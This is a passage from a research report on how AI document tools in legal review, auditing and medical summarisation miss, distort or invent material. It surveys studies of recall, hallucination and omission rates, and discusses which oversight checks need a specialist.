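The intended reader can also affect what a tool leaves out. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two language models summarise 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. For each case they requested a plain summary, one for a judge, and one for the lawyer on each side. Summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes included fewer of the facts than plain summaries or those for judges. Shorter length is unlikely to explain the gap, because one model's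 defence summaries averaged 670 words and its plain ones 337.

For those lawyers, the researchers had told the models to produce arguments that supported the client, and the models roughly did so. In a firm, however, a central team may write the prompt, and the lawyer who reads the summary may not know what the instructions were.

Cho and colleagues studied summaries, whereas *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment on professional readers. In it, 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions with the help of a model's answers and the source passages it cited. Some of the answers or citations were wrong, and the invitations to take part did not mention this. The physicians' accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Because they saw answers as well as passages, the result doesn't isolate the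 effect of which passages the model selected. It does show that a tool can improve professional judgement on average and still mislead in particular cases.

### How the tool groups and labels material

How a tool groups documents affects which ones a reader compares. Suppose a tool accurately lists all twelve accounting entries posted after the year-end close. If it groups them by account, the auditor sees one or two late entries in each of nine accounts and may assume they are clerical errors. If it groups them by employee, she sees all twelve under one name.

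A label can have the same effect as an omission. The "walk away" clause in the supply agreement might appear under "Pricing", because it concerns a failure to agree a price. A lawyer who opens only the "Termination" group would miss it, even though the tool had found it.

Labels are also hard to question. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 experts in law, medicine, journalism and the public sector. One legal expert described how courts used to hear probation officers explain why a defendant might reoffend, but now received a risk score instead. Defence lawyers could cross-examine the officers about their reasons, which they can't do with a score. The same expert objected to AI's "undeserved veneer of neutrality and objectivity". An auditor who receives a contract marked "low risk" can't easily question the rating either, unless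 she can see the signs it is based on.

There is little experimental evidence on how AI tools group legal or audit documents. The closest comes from social media, where a 2026 study by Govers and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that AI summaries led readers to see polarised discussions as balanced. Displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed also increased conformity with the majority view. That percentage is much like a label on a group of documents, but applying findings about online arguments to audit evidence is a large step. For now, the claim that grouping affects professional conclusions is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

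### What a summary stresses

Even with the right documents in a sensible order, a summary must give some points more space than others. Xu and colleagues tested how this emphasis affects readers by varying whether the summary stressed the benefits or the harms of an issue. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits became more favourable by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and those who read about harms became less favourable by a similar amount. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly affected intentions and policy support. The researchers chose the slant themselves, so the experiment shows how readers respond to slant but not how often tools produce it.

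Tools produce some slant even when they are not instructed to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of media interviews and product reviews with their sources. Most of the models changed the framing, for example from positive to neutral, in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. The models it tested are now old. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models on news articles and found that their summaries often contained more framing than summaries by people, particularly on science and public health.

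The Swiss study suggests that slant can be hard to detect by counting facts. For each summary, Cho and colleagues compared the share of facts favourable to the defence that it included with the share of unfavourable facts. In criminal cases, summaries written for the defence favoured it by about 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on which model assessed them. The plain summaries favoured it by about 5 points, so by this measure writing for the defence added no slant.

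Three people with Swiss legal training judged all the defence summaries they read from one model to be favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of the summaries the same model wrote for prosecutors. They looked at only five criminal cases, and their agreement with one another was moderate. If they were right, the slant came mostly from emphasis and arrangement, and a check on which facts were present would have missed it.

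### A misleading summary without a false sentence

In an invented case, an auditor must decide whether there is serious doubt that a company can keep trading for another year. The company's bank loan requires it to hold at least £2 million in cash at the end of each quarter. A document tool summarises the board minutes in three sentences, all of them true.

| The summary | Also in the minutes |
|---|---|
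| The company met its loan condition on 31 December, with £2.3 million in cash. | At the finance director's request, a customer paid £900,000 early on 30 December. |
| The bank confirmed in January that the loan remains available. | The confirmation lapses if the company fails the test on 31 March. |
| The board approved a budget that shows £2.4 million in cash on 31 March. | The budget includes £700,000 from a contract renewal, and the customer has asked for more time to decide. |

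The auditor would conclude from the left-hand column that the company has passed one test and will pass the next with £400,000 to spare. The full minutes show that without the early payment it would have held only £1.4 million in December and failed. They also show that it will fall £300,000 short in March unless a hesitant customer signs in time. She might still decide that the company can survive, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to ask about other sources of cash, as she would need to do first.

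As with the supply agreement, the citations would all be accurate. Whether she found the problem would depend on how far she read beyond the cited sentences. The FRC's advice to include any item of uncertain relevance would probably bring in the condition on the bank's confirmation. It might not bring in the customer's request for more time, which looks like an ordinary sales matter until someone connects it with the loan. A tool that filed the loan under "Financing" and the renewal under "Sales" would make that connection even harder to see.

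### What professionals say they lose

The auditor would have been more likely to make that connection if she had read the minutes herself. In an interview with Yu and colleagues, a legal expert made a similar point about litigation. Tools that sort evidence before a trial can be extremely useful, the expert said, but it was also valuable to have an associate who "knew the entire case and read every document". Such a lawyer sometimes notices a document that the software had no reason to rank highly. A firm could lose this benefit without ever having listed it among anyone's tasks.

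In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals and showed them a prototype that keeps the full text but greys out words the software rates as less important. Several feared they would skip a phrase such as "at least", or miss the difference between "must" and "may". One called the prototype "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word.

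Of the people who compared the prototype's greyed-out text with AI summaries, ten preferred the prototype and four preferred the summaries. One of the ten said of summaries, "I don't know what got left out." With the prototype, readers can at least see what the software has greyed out and disagree with its choices.

Some interviewees protect themselves by reading the source before they use the tool. Three used AI summaries only after reading the document, to check their own understanding. Another pointed the tool at passages they had already found problematic, and avoided summaries of whole documents for fear of losing detail. The shopping experiment gives some support for reading the source first. But four others used summaries as a first reading, and one of them described AI as a way to "double check your work with no bias", which is almost the opposite of the warning about a veneer of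 neutrality.

These are the views of small groups, and only two of the 16 people Yu and colleagues interviewed worked in law. Interviews can show what professionals value in reading the source, but not how often losing that leads to a wrong conclusion.

### People also select badly

Objections to an AI tool's selection of documents carry weight only if the alternative is better. Reading everything is often impossible, so in many cases the realistic alternative is a selection made by a tired person. Of the 22 people Swoopes and colleagues interviewed, 12 complained about the volume and density of their reading, which could run to thousands of pages, and some described mental fatigue. Fifteen said they often or very often skim long documents, though one interviewee called skimming "an invitation to [make] mistakes".

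The older research on auditors supports this defence of the tools. Those auditors showed order effects without any AI, because a paper file has an order too. A junior who writes a memo for her manager also decides what to stress, and may leave out a document because she ran out of time or didn't understand it. With little extra work, a tool can search again for evidence against an emerging conclusion or place two conflicting documents side by side. It can also find a clause on page 900 that no one would have reached.

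Direct comparisons have produced mixed results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which the AI had written. The median AI summary scored 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, against 5 for the physicians' versions. Correctness was similar, the AI versions were more concise, and the total scores did not differ. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI ones. The difference in trust is probably a better guide than the total score, which gives a missing diagnosis the same weight as a wordy paragraph.

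A trial in real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no detectable, systematic change in specialists' notes when a chatbot had prepared the consultation. A classifier did barely better than chance at identifying the notes from assisted consultations, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's assessments, but weaker evidence against harm from omissions, because the notes as a group could look the same even if the chatbot left out a different important symptom for each of a few patients.

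### A fair test against a junior

Most comparisons ask clinicians to rate summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians gave blind ratings to AI and human summaries of 70 simulated patient records. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) used paired ratings for 99 emergency visits. But a rater may give a high score to a summary that would lead her to the wrong decision, as the board-minutes case shows. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how well physicians could answer questions about particular patients, which is closer to measuring judgement.

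An audit firm could also test how the tool's selection affects the conclusion. A panel of experienced auditors would first read a set of completed files in full and agree on an answer for each. In some files, the answer should depend on a document with unusual wording or no obvious link to the question. Juniors would prepare a selection from each file in the hours normally budgeted, and the tool would prepare one of the same length. The firm would then randomly assign seniors one of the two selections, without saying where it came from, and compare their conclusions with the panel's. A third group would work from the whole file under the same time limit, to show whether either selection was better than none.

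The test would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to detect a fall in correct conclusions from 80% to 70% by the usual statistical standards, and more if the same seniors judged several files.

The firm should also look at which documents the juniors and the tool each missed. Ten juniors will probably miss different things, while one tool may miss the same kind of clause in every file. Even if their average scores were equal, the tool's errors would recur across thousands of audits, and colleagues using the same tool would be less likely to notice them.

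## How often do the tools miss, distort or invent material?

Published error rates for AI document tools range from under 2% to over 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. Some count wrong sentences and others wrong answers, and several combine distortion and fabrication in one figure. Researchers also differ in how they determine the right answer. The oldest research is on omissions, and its best-known study is of lawyers who believed they had found most of the documents they needed.

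### Why omissions are hard to see

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM keyword search system, on almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) held for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches and sent back the results, and the lawyers could ask for further searches as often as they liked. Searching for a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, the share the lawyers had said the defence needed.

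The researchers then took random samples of documents that the searches had missed, from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests the researchers measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. True recall may have been even lower, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

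The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. One request concerned an accident, which many documents called an "event", a "problem" or a "difficulty". People who may have been to blame tended to use euphemisms such as "unfortunate situation", so the search was weakest on some of the documents a lawyer would most want to read. In another case, the researchers found four other names for a device called "trap correction", including "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time.

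Modern tools can match texts that share no words, so this explanation for low recall is partly out of date, but the explanation for the lawyers' confidence still applies. They saw only what the search returned, and about four in five of those documents were relevant. Blair and Maron point out that people are much better at recognising an important document than at remembering one that is absent. The lawyers' ratings were almost perfectly consistent when they saw the same documents again, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

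Readers can catch a fabricated case by looking it up and a distorted sentence by comparing it with its source, although some lawyers have filed fabricated citations in court without checking them. Omissions are harder to catch because someone has to search the material the tool rejected, and firms buy these tools to avoid that search.

### Missed documents in a recent review

In litigation and investigations, a party must often hand over every document that answers a formal request. Lawyers call these documents responsive. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's ability to identify them. They used 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The tool was Relativity's aiR for Review, which they understood to be using a May 2024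 version of GPT-4o, now an old model.

The team wrote instructions based on the guidance given to the original human reviewers and revised them twice after trials on 50 documents. Two lawyers who had led the original review then divided the 1,600 documents between them and decided which were responsive. They were told not to defer to the tool or to the earlier reviewers.

| Tool's label | Documents | Responsive, according to the lawyers |
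|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| **Total** | **1,600** | **559** |

If the company had handed over only the documents labelled relevant, recall would have been 83.9% and precision 84.7%. (Keeling and colleagues reported 89% recall in a prepublication version.) Lawyers widely accept recall of 70% to 75% from the older machine-learning tools used for this work, so the result is good by the profession's standard. The tool still missed 90 of the 559 responsive documents.

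Most of those 90 were in the borderline group. Treating borderline documents as responsive would have raised recall to 96.2% and cut precision to 58.4%. If lawyers instead read all 368 borderline documents, they would find about one responsive document in every five. The number of missed documents therefore depends partly on how much further reading the firm will pay for.

A tool's score also depends on who decides the right answer. In a separate test of labels for particular issues, the tool disagreed with the original reviewers about 380 documents. The lawyers sided entirely with the tool on 167 of these and entirely with the reviewers on 126, with mixed verdicts on the rest. Treating the original coding as correct would have counted many of the reviewers' mistakes as the tool's. The lawyers' decisions were probably better than the original coding, but each document had only one final judge,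 so the study can't show how often the lawyers would have disagreed with each other.

The tool did much worse when the answer depended on information outside a document's text. One issue covered only documents from 2023. The tool found all 17 relevant documents but also selected 76 others, largely because it could not use the dates stored with each file. It also missed many relevant spreadsheets and charts. On a separate set of workpapers, the team abandoned the issue test after a sample of 50. The tool could not tell whether someone had ticked a box, had trouble separating a template's wording from what staff had typed into it, and read each paper without its cover page. These findings are relevant to auditors because their files contain many forms, checklists and spreadsheets.

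The team had also excluded about 6% of documents before the test because they contained no text, or too little or too much of it. The 84% recall figure therefore applies only to documents the tool could read, in one matter. Keeling and colleagues cite a 2024 test on another matter that found 96% recall and 60% precision, close to their own result with borderline documents included. They work at a law firm that uses such tools for clients, which might bias them in the tools' favour, but they also reported the poor results.

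### Wrong answers in legal research

Document review starts with a fixed set of files, whereas a legal research tool searches a large body of law and writes an answer, so it can distort or invent law as well as miss it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 preregistered questions to three commercial research tools between March and May 2024. Some came from bar exams, and others concerned recent changes in the law, differences between courts or mistaken assumptions by the user.

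The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement, so the category includes distortions and fabrications. Incomplete answers did not address the question or lacked proper citations. A fourth grader independently checked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

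| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

The last column, calculated from the other columns' rounded figures, changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to most questions, and when it did give one, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool. It appears as safe as Lexis+ AI only when the questions it didn't fully answer are included. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for a false statement.

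Many of the errors involved real cases. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California appeal court reversed a ruling that a restriction on running a grocery store was unenforceable, but Westlaw's tool cited the case as finding the restriction potentially unenforceable. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but such a claim can be true of every link even when the text beside it states the opposite of what the court decided. In another answer, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

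These results are out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test and the underlying models have changed several times. Vals AI, an evaluation company, published a later independent test, *VLAIR*, in October 2025, using answers collected that July. It compared three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI.

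Large law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, with reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had produced it. The AI products' average accuracy scores were between 78% and 81% on the questions they answered. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products received 74% to 78%, and the lawyers who answered the questions received 69%.

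Graders could give partial credit, so an average score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers scored zero less often than the AI products, and Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' shorter answers lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer. The report does not give separate rates for omission, distortion and fabrication. A low mark for sources could mean that a citation was missing, irrelevant or invented.

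Scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions covering more than one jurisdiction. When asked to survey the law of all 50 states, Alexi summarised a secondary source instead of looking for each state's law, and its answer was incomplete. Users can more easily spot a failure, and know to look elsewhere, when the tool reports that it could not find the right documents, as Midpage and ChatGPT each did eight times.

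The test probably made searching easier than it is in practice, since many questions specified the jurisdiction to search. It also allowed no follow-up questions, which could have made the tools look worse. Comparing the 80% figure with Lexis+ AI's 65% does not measure progress, because the products, questions and scoring were all different.

The market leaders' absence is a more serious gap. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) says Thomson Reuters took part in an earlier Vals report on tasks such as extraction and summarisation. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the leading vendors did not take part in the research test, and that the publication had asked LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters to explain. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals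 Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. Thomson Reuters also refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's tool three times before their first results appeared. If vendors withdraw when they expect or receive poor scores, the published averages will be too high.

### Errors in accounting work

An accountant closing the month's books has to find several documents and carry figures correctly from one to the next. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 160 such tasks. Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, built the test with Ramp, which has its own AI accounting product, and released the results in July 2026. Forty-two accounting experts created ten fictional companies, wrote the tasks and set pass-or-fail criteria for each answer. The tasks required 7.5 files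 on average, and the model had to find many of them itself.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent model, got only 2.6% completely right in all eight attempts, or about four of the 160 tasks. A firm that tried a tool once and liked the answer would have learned little about how well the tool would perform later.

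Claude Fable 5 also did better with a higher spending limit, meeting 11.8% of the criteria at $1 per task and 55.2% at $50. A model's error rate therefore means little to a firm that doesn't know how much computing its own tool uses on each job.

Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and incomplete searches and missed instructions together accounted for 17% to 36%. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. The report was real, but the model misjudged what it could authorise, so the error is closer to distortion than to fabrication. These proportions cover only low-scoring attempts, and a language model assigned the categories, so they don't show how common each error is in ordinary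 use.

A task from the public practice set shows how an answer can look thorough despite an omission. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs paid on behalf of clients. It confirmed that two balances matched at zero, completed several other checks and found a $2,950 labelling mistake. It concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment, but the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset. The model had retrieved the bills but never opened the addendum that allowed the firm to recover the fees from the client. Its answer met 11 of the 24 criteria. An accountant reading it would have seen several correct checks and no sign that the model had skipped the addendum.

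The test's designers made it hard by keeping tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly, so 56.4% is not an estimate of accuracy in a typical accounts department. They also left out tasks that required a person's help, although a real accountant can ask a colleague when something is unclear. A language model graded the answers, but in a check on 1,687 criteria it agreed with the majority of three experts 97.1% of the time. The results give auditors good reason to doubt that a tool will draw the right conclusion even when it has the right documents. However, the test contains no audit work, so auditors cannot apply its error rate to an audit.

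### Errors in summaries

For summaries, most of the counts come from medicine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who test medical summaries, gives a range of reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The models and records behind these figures vary, but the unit of counting can also make a large difference. Suppose that 1.5% of the sentences in a tool's summaries contain an invention, that each summary has 40 sentences, and that the errors occur independently. The share of summaries with at least one invention would be:

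1 − (1 − 0.015)⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

For the same tool, a vendor could truthfully advertise 1.5% and a hospital could truthfully report 45%. The hospital's figure is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to rely on the summary in front of her.

The type of error matters too. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on clot removal after a stroke, found hallucinations at rates of 23% to 25% in four models. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for a blood vessel, and 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. Many of these were probably distortions, because the original reports named a vessel and a side. In one case, a model classified a successful procedure as unsuccessful. A search for invented facts could miss such errors, because every term the model used might also appear in the original report.

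*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 visits with the doctors' original notes. Both models are now old. The summaries contained fabrications and omissions, but the average error had a low potential for harm, so a high error count may overstate the danger. The results also suggested that different types of error may occur in different parts of a summary, so a reviewer who checks only one part could catch most errors of one type and few of another.

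A tool that invents less may also omit more, so a firm that compares tools on fabrication alone might choose the one that leaves out the most. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, evaluators found four inventions in GPT-4's summaries of intensive care records and none in those from ChatGPT or Llama 2. But the ChatGPT and Llama 2 summaries were less comprehensive, and the evaluators complained about missing events and treatments. These summaries contained fewer inventions partly because they made fewer statements.

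Few tests report both omission and hallucination rates. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) reports both for advice on treating strokes. With a single model, the omission rate was 38.5% and the hallucination rate 33.6%. Using several cooperating models cut them to 24.5% and 20.6%. Omissions were more common in both versions, but the ratio may be different for summarising a file, which is a different task from recommending a treatment.

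Evidence from one hospital may not apply to another. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes Bednarczyk and colleagues' review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two studies tested a model on data from outside the institutions that developed it, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

### Estimating what a tool missed

A published rate gives a firm a rough idea of what to expect, but the firm's own documents may be easier or harder than those in the test. In a large document review, the firm can estimate how much the tool missed with a standard check, which is to sample the documents the tool rejected. The share of rejected documents that are relevant is called elusion. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that courts and opposing parties are right to demand more verification as lawyers rely on AI to find documents.

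Suppose a tool searches 100,000 documents and selects 12,000. Lawyers read the selection and find that 80% of it, or 9,600 documents, is relevant. They then read a random sample of 2,000 from the 88,000 rejected documents and find 20 relevant ones. Elusion in the sample is 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%. If the same share holds for all the rejected documents:

estimated misses = 88,000 × 1% = 880

estimated recall = 9,600 ÷ (9,600 + 880) ≈ 92%

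Another random sample would probably contain a slightly different number of relevant documents. A 95% confidence interval allows for this variation. If the lawyers repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval from each sample, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. Here the interval for the misses runs from about 540 to 1,360, which gives a range for recall of about 88% to 95%.

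The 1% figure is reassuring only if the tool found many relevant documents. If it had found only 880 instead of 9,600, the same elusion would mean it had missed half of the relevant documents. When a firm reports elusion without recall, the other side lacks the recall figure it needs.

Even a sample with no relevant documents wouldn't prove that the tool had found everything. The glossary by Ahmadia and colleagues gives a shortcut, the rule of three. If a sample of *n* documents contains no relevant ones, the upper 95% limit on their share is about 3 ÷ *n*. For a sample of 2,000, that is 0.15%, so the tool could still have missed up to about 130 relevant documents among the 88,000 rejected.

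The calculation also assumes that the people reading the sample recognise every relevant document. If they found 20 but overlooked another 20, the estimate of misses should be 1,760, and recall would fall to about 85%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of mistake, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it if the same readers kept overlooking the same kind of document.

The estimate also can't show whether one of the missed documents would decide the case. If one decisive document is among the 88,000, a random sample of 2,000 has only about a 2.3% chance of including it. Even if the sample includes it, someone who understands the dispute has to recognise its importance. If the sample misses it, the lawyers could correctly report 92% recall and still lose the case because they never saw that document.

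## Which checks need a specialist?

A clerk can draw a random sample of the documents a tool rejected and calculate the tool's recall, but recognising the document that decides a dispute takes someone who understands the dispute. Most oversight involves both kinds of work, and the mix affects its cost. In the £11,000 audit example, the tool saved money only if seniors did less than about 12 of the 15 hours of checking. A firm therefore needs to know which checks it can hand to software or junior staff.

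The table divides oversight into nine tasks. A trained non-specialist here means someone, such as a new audit assistant, who has practised a task and can follow a written procedure but lacks domain expertise.

| Task | What the checker must know | Software | Trained non-specialist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a source exists | Where to look it up | Yes | Follows up failed look-ups | Not needed |
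| Match a quotation | The exact text of the source | Yes | Resolves unclear matches | Not needed |
| Confirm that the source supports the claim | What the passage means | First pass only | Plain factual claims | Technical claims |
| Confirm that it is current and applies here | Later changes and the facts of the case | Recorded changes | Versions, dates and parties | Whether it applies |
| Notice a conflict between documents | Which documents bear on the same fact | Direct contradictions | Direct contradictions | Conflicts of technical meaning |
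| Notice what is absent | What a complete file would contain | Only against a list | Only against a list | Writes the list and looks beyond it |
| Weigh the evidence | How far to trust each source | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Decide that the evidence suffices | The cost of a mistake and what else exists | Calculations only | No | Yes |
| Set the search criteria | What matters, what people call it and where they keep it | Suggests terms | Applies a template | Yes |

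The entries for support, absence, weighing and search criteria are the most doubtful.

### Existence and quotations

With a method and a good database, a person could check whether a cited source exists without understanding the paper that cites it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked suspicious references in conference papers by searching for any identifier, such as a page number or link, and then for the title. It classed a reference as fabricated if the search found no matching work, or if at least two of the reference's key details differed from the closest match. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes free software that makes similar comparisons against three scholarly databases.

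Specialists may not think to check citations. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and found 100 fabricated citations in more than 50 of them. Three to five expert referees had reviewed each of those papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who tested an AI question-answering system examined numbers and technical details closely, but most did not investigate its citations.

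A person still has to follow up when a citation-checking tool can't find a source. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five such tools and found that they misread references, lacked some records and gave inconsistent results. Checking that a source exists is simpler in an audit, where the source is usually a file in the client's records. A forged file would pass this check, but judging whether a document is genuine is part of weighing the evidence.

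Ordinary text-comparison software can check a quotation if it has an accurate copy of the source. Ellipses, square brackets and poor scans cause some false mismatches, which a trained assistant can resolve by reading the original. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools caught 95.2% of the quotations in which the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms.

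It also raised many false alarms. Across all types of error, its recall was 84.4% and its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was 55.0%, so only about 41% of its warnings were correct.

### Support for the claim

A source can exist, match the quotation and still fail to support the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal text with the material it cited, and asked whether the material supported the passage. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma substituted an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number within the same case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. The models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic, so they might accept a page about remedies as support for a claim that the law requires notice.

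A model that catches more citation errors can also wrongly flag many more valid citations. Suppose 10 of a document's 100 citations point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about four of the 10 errors and wrongly flag about four of the 90 valid citations. GPT-4o would catch about six errors but wrongly flag 31 valid citations. Newer models may do better, but for now this check can only be a first pass.

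People without specialist knowledge can do some of the checking. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers researched whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool had more practice, though some of the improvement may reflect which workers returned. The sentences came from answers to ordinary users' questions, so many were probably easier to check than a point of law.

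An audit assistant can probably confirm that a contract sets a price of £40 a unit, but a claim that a clause transfers control of the goods should be checked by someone who knows the accounting standard. This division of work can fail if the assistant doesn't realise that "control" has a technical meaning. She will then approve the claim instead of passing it on, so a specialist has to tell her in advance which claims to refer.

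### Current sources and conflicting documents

Legal databases flag cases that later courts have overruled, and an assistant can check that a contract is the signed version and names the right parties. But records can be out of date. For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers who check facts for company transactions and similar work. One said that some public registers don't update on time, so she couldn't tell whether missing data didn't exist or hadn't been published yet.

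Deciding whether a source applies to the case usually takes more knowledge. Another lawyer gave the example of regional differences in labour law that affect who can get a maternity allowance. Someone who doesn't know the rule varies by region has no reason to check the region.

Software can compare two documents once it has both and someone has identified the facts that should agree. Han and colleagues argue that existing legal tools can highlight a missing warranty clause but can't detect that an ownership disclosure in one agreement conflicts with shareholder information in another. They did not test this, and a current language model given both documents would probably find such a direct contradiction.

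Conflicts between documents that seem unrelated are harder to spot. In the board-minutes example, only a reader who understood the loan condition would have seen why a customer's request for more time mattered.

### What is absent

AI models are much better at checking what a document contains than at noticing what it lacks. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models did poorly at detecting text that researchers had removed, and did worse when less was missing. Models may therefore be particularly likely to overlook a single document missing from a file.

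Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges could tell accurate notes of medical consultations from flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The judges had the transcript and rated both versions. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when one had been removed.

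Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not produce a usable check. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors, so people may not share the model's weakness in detecting omissions.

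The two-step method worked because the transcript contained every fact the model needed to list. There is no such source for documents missing from an audit file, so the list has to come from someone who knows what a complete file would contain. That is why the table gives this task to a specialist. This placement is doubtful, though, because a specialist can write the list once, and software or an assistant can then apply it to many files. Each audit would then need the specialist only for omissions the list doesn't anticipate.

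### Weighing the evidence and setting the search

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish legal examination and had it mark AI-written answers. Its marks for style were broadly similar to a human committee's, but it largely missed the weaknesses in law and logic that the committee found.

By contrast, the more recent *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 rated the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer much as experts did. Some also found errors in the papers that the human evaluator had missed. However, the models tended to point out the same limitations as one another, while the experts made different and complementary points, so a second model may add less than a second expert.

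These results cast doubt on whether weighing evidence always needs a specialist. A research paper sets out its methods in a standard form, and a model can assess them from the text. But the reliability of a client's statement often depends on facts outside the document, such as who wrote it and what that person stood to gain. One of the 18 lawyers Han and colleagues interviewed said that shareholders may conceal shares that other people hold for them. Twelve said that site visits were critical in high-stakes transactions. However, 13 had no more than two years' experience, so the interviews are better evidence of what lawyers do than of how much expertise the work requires.

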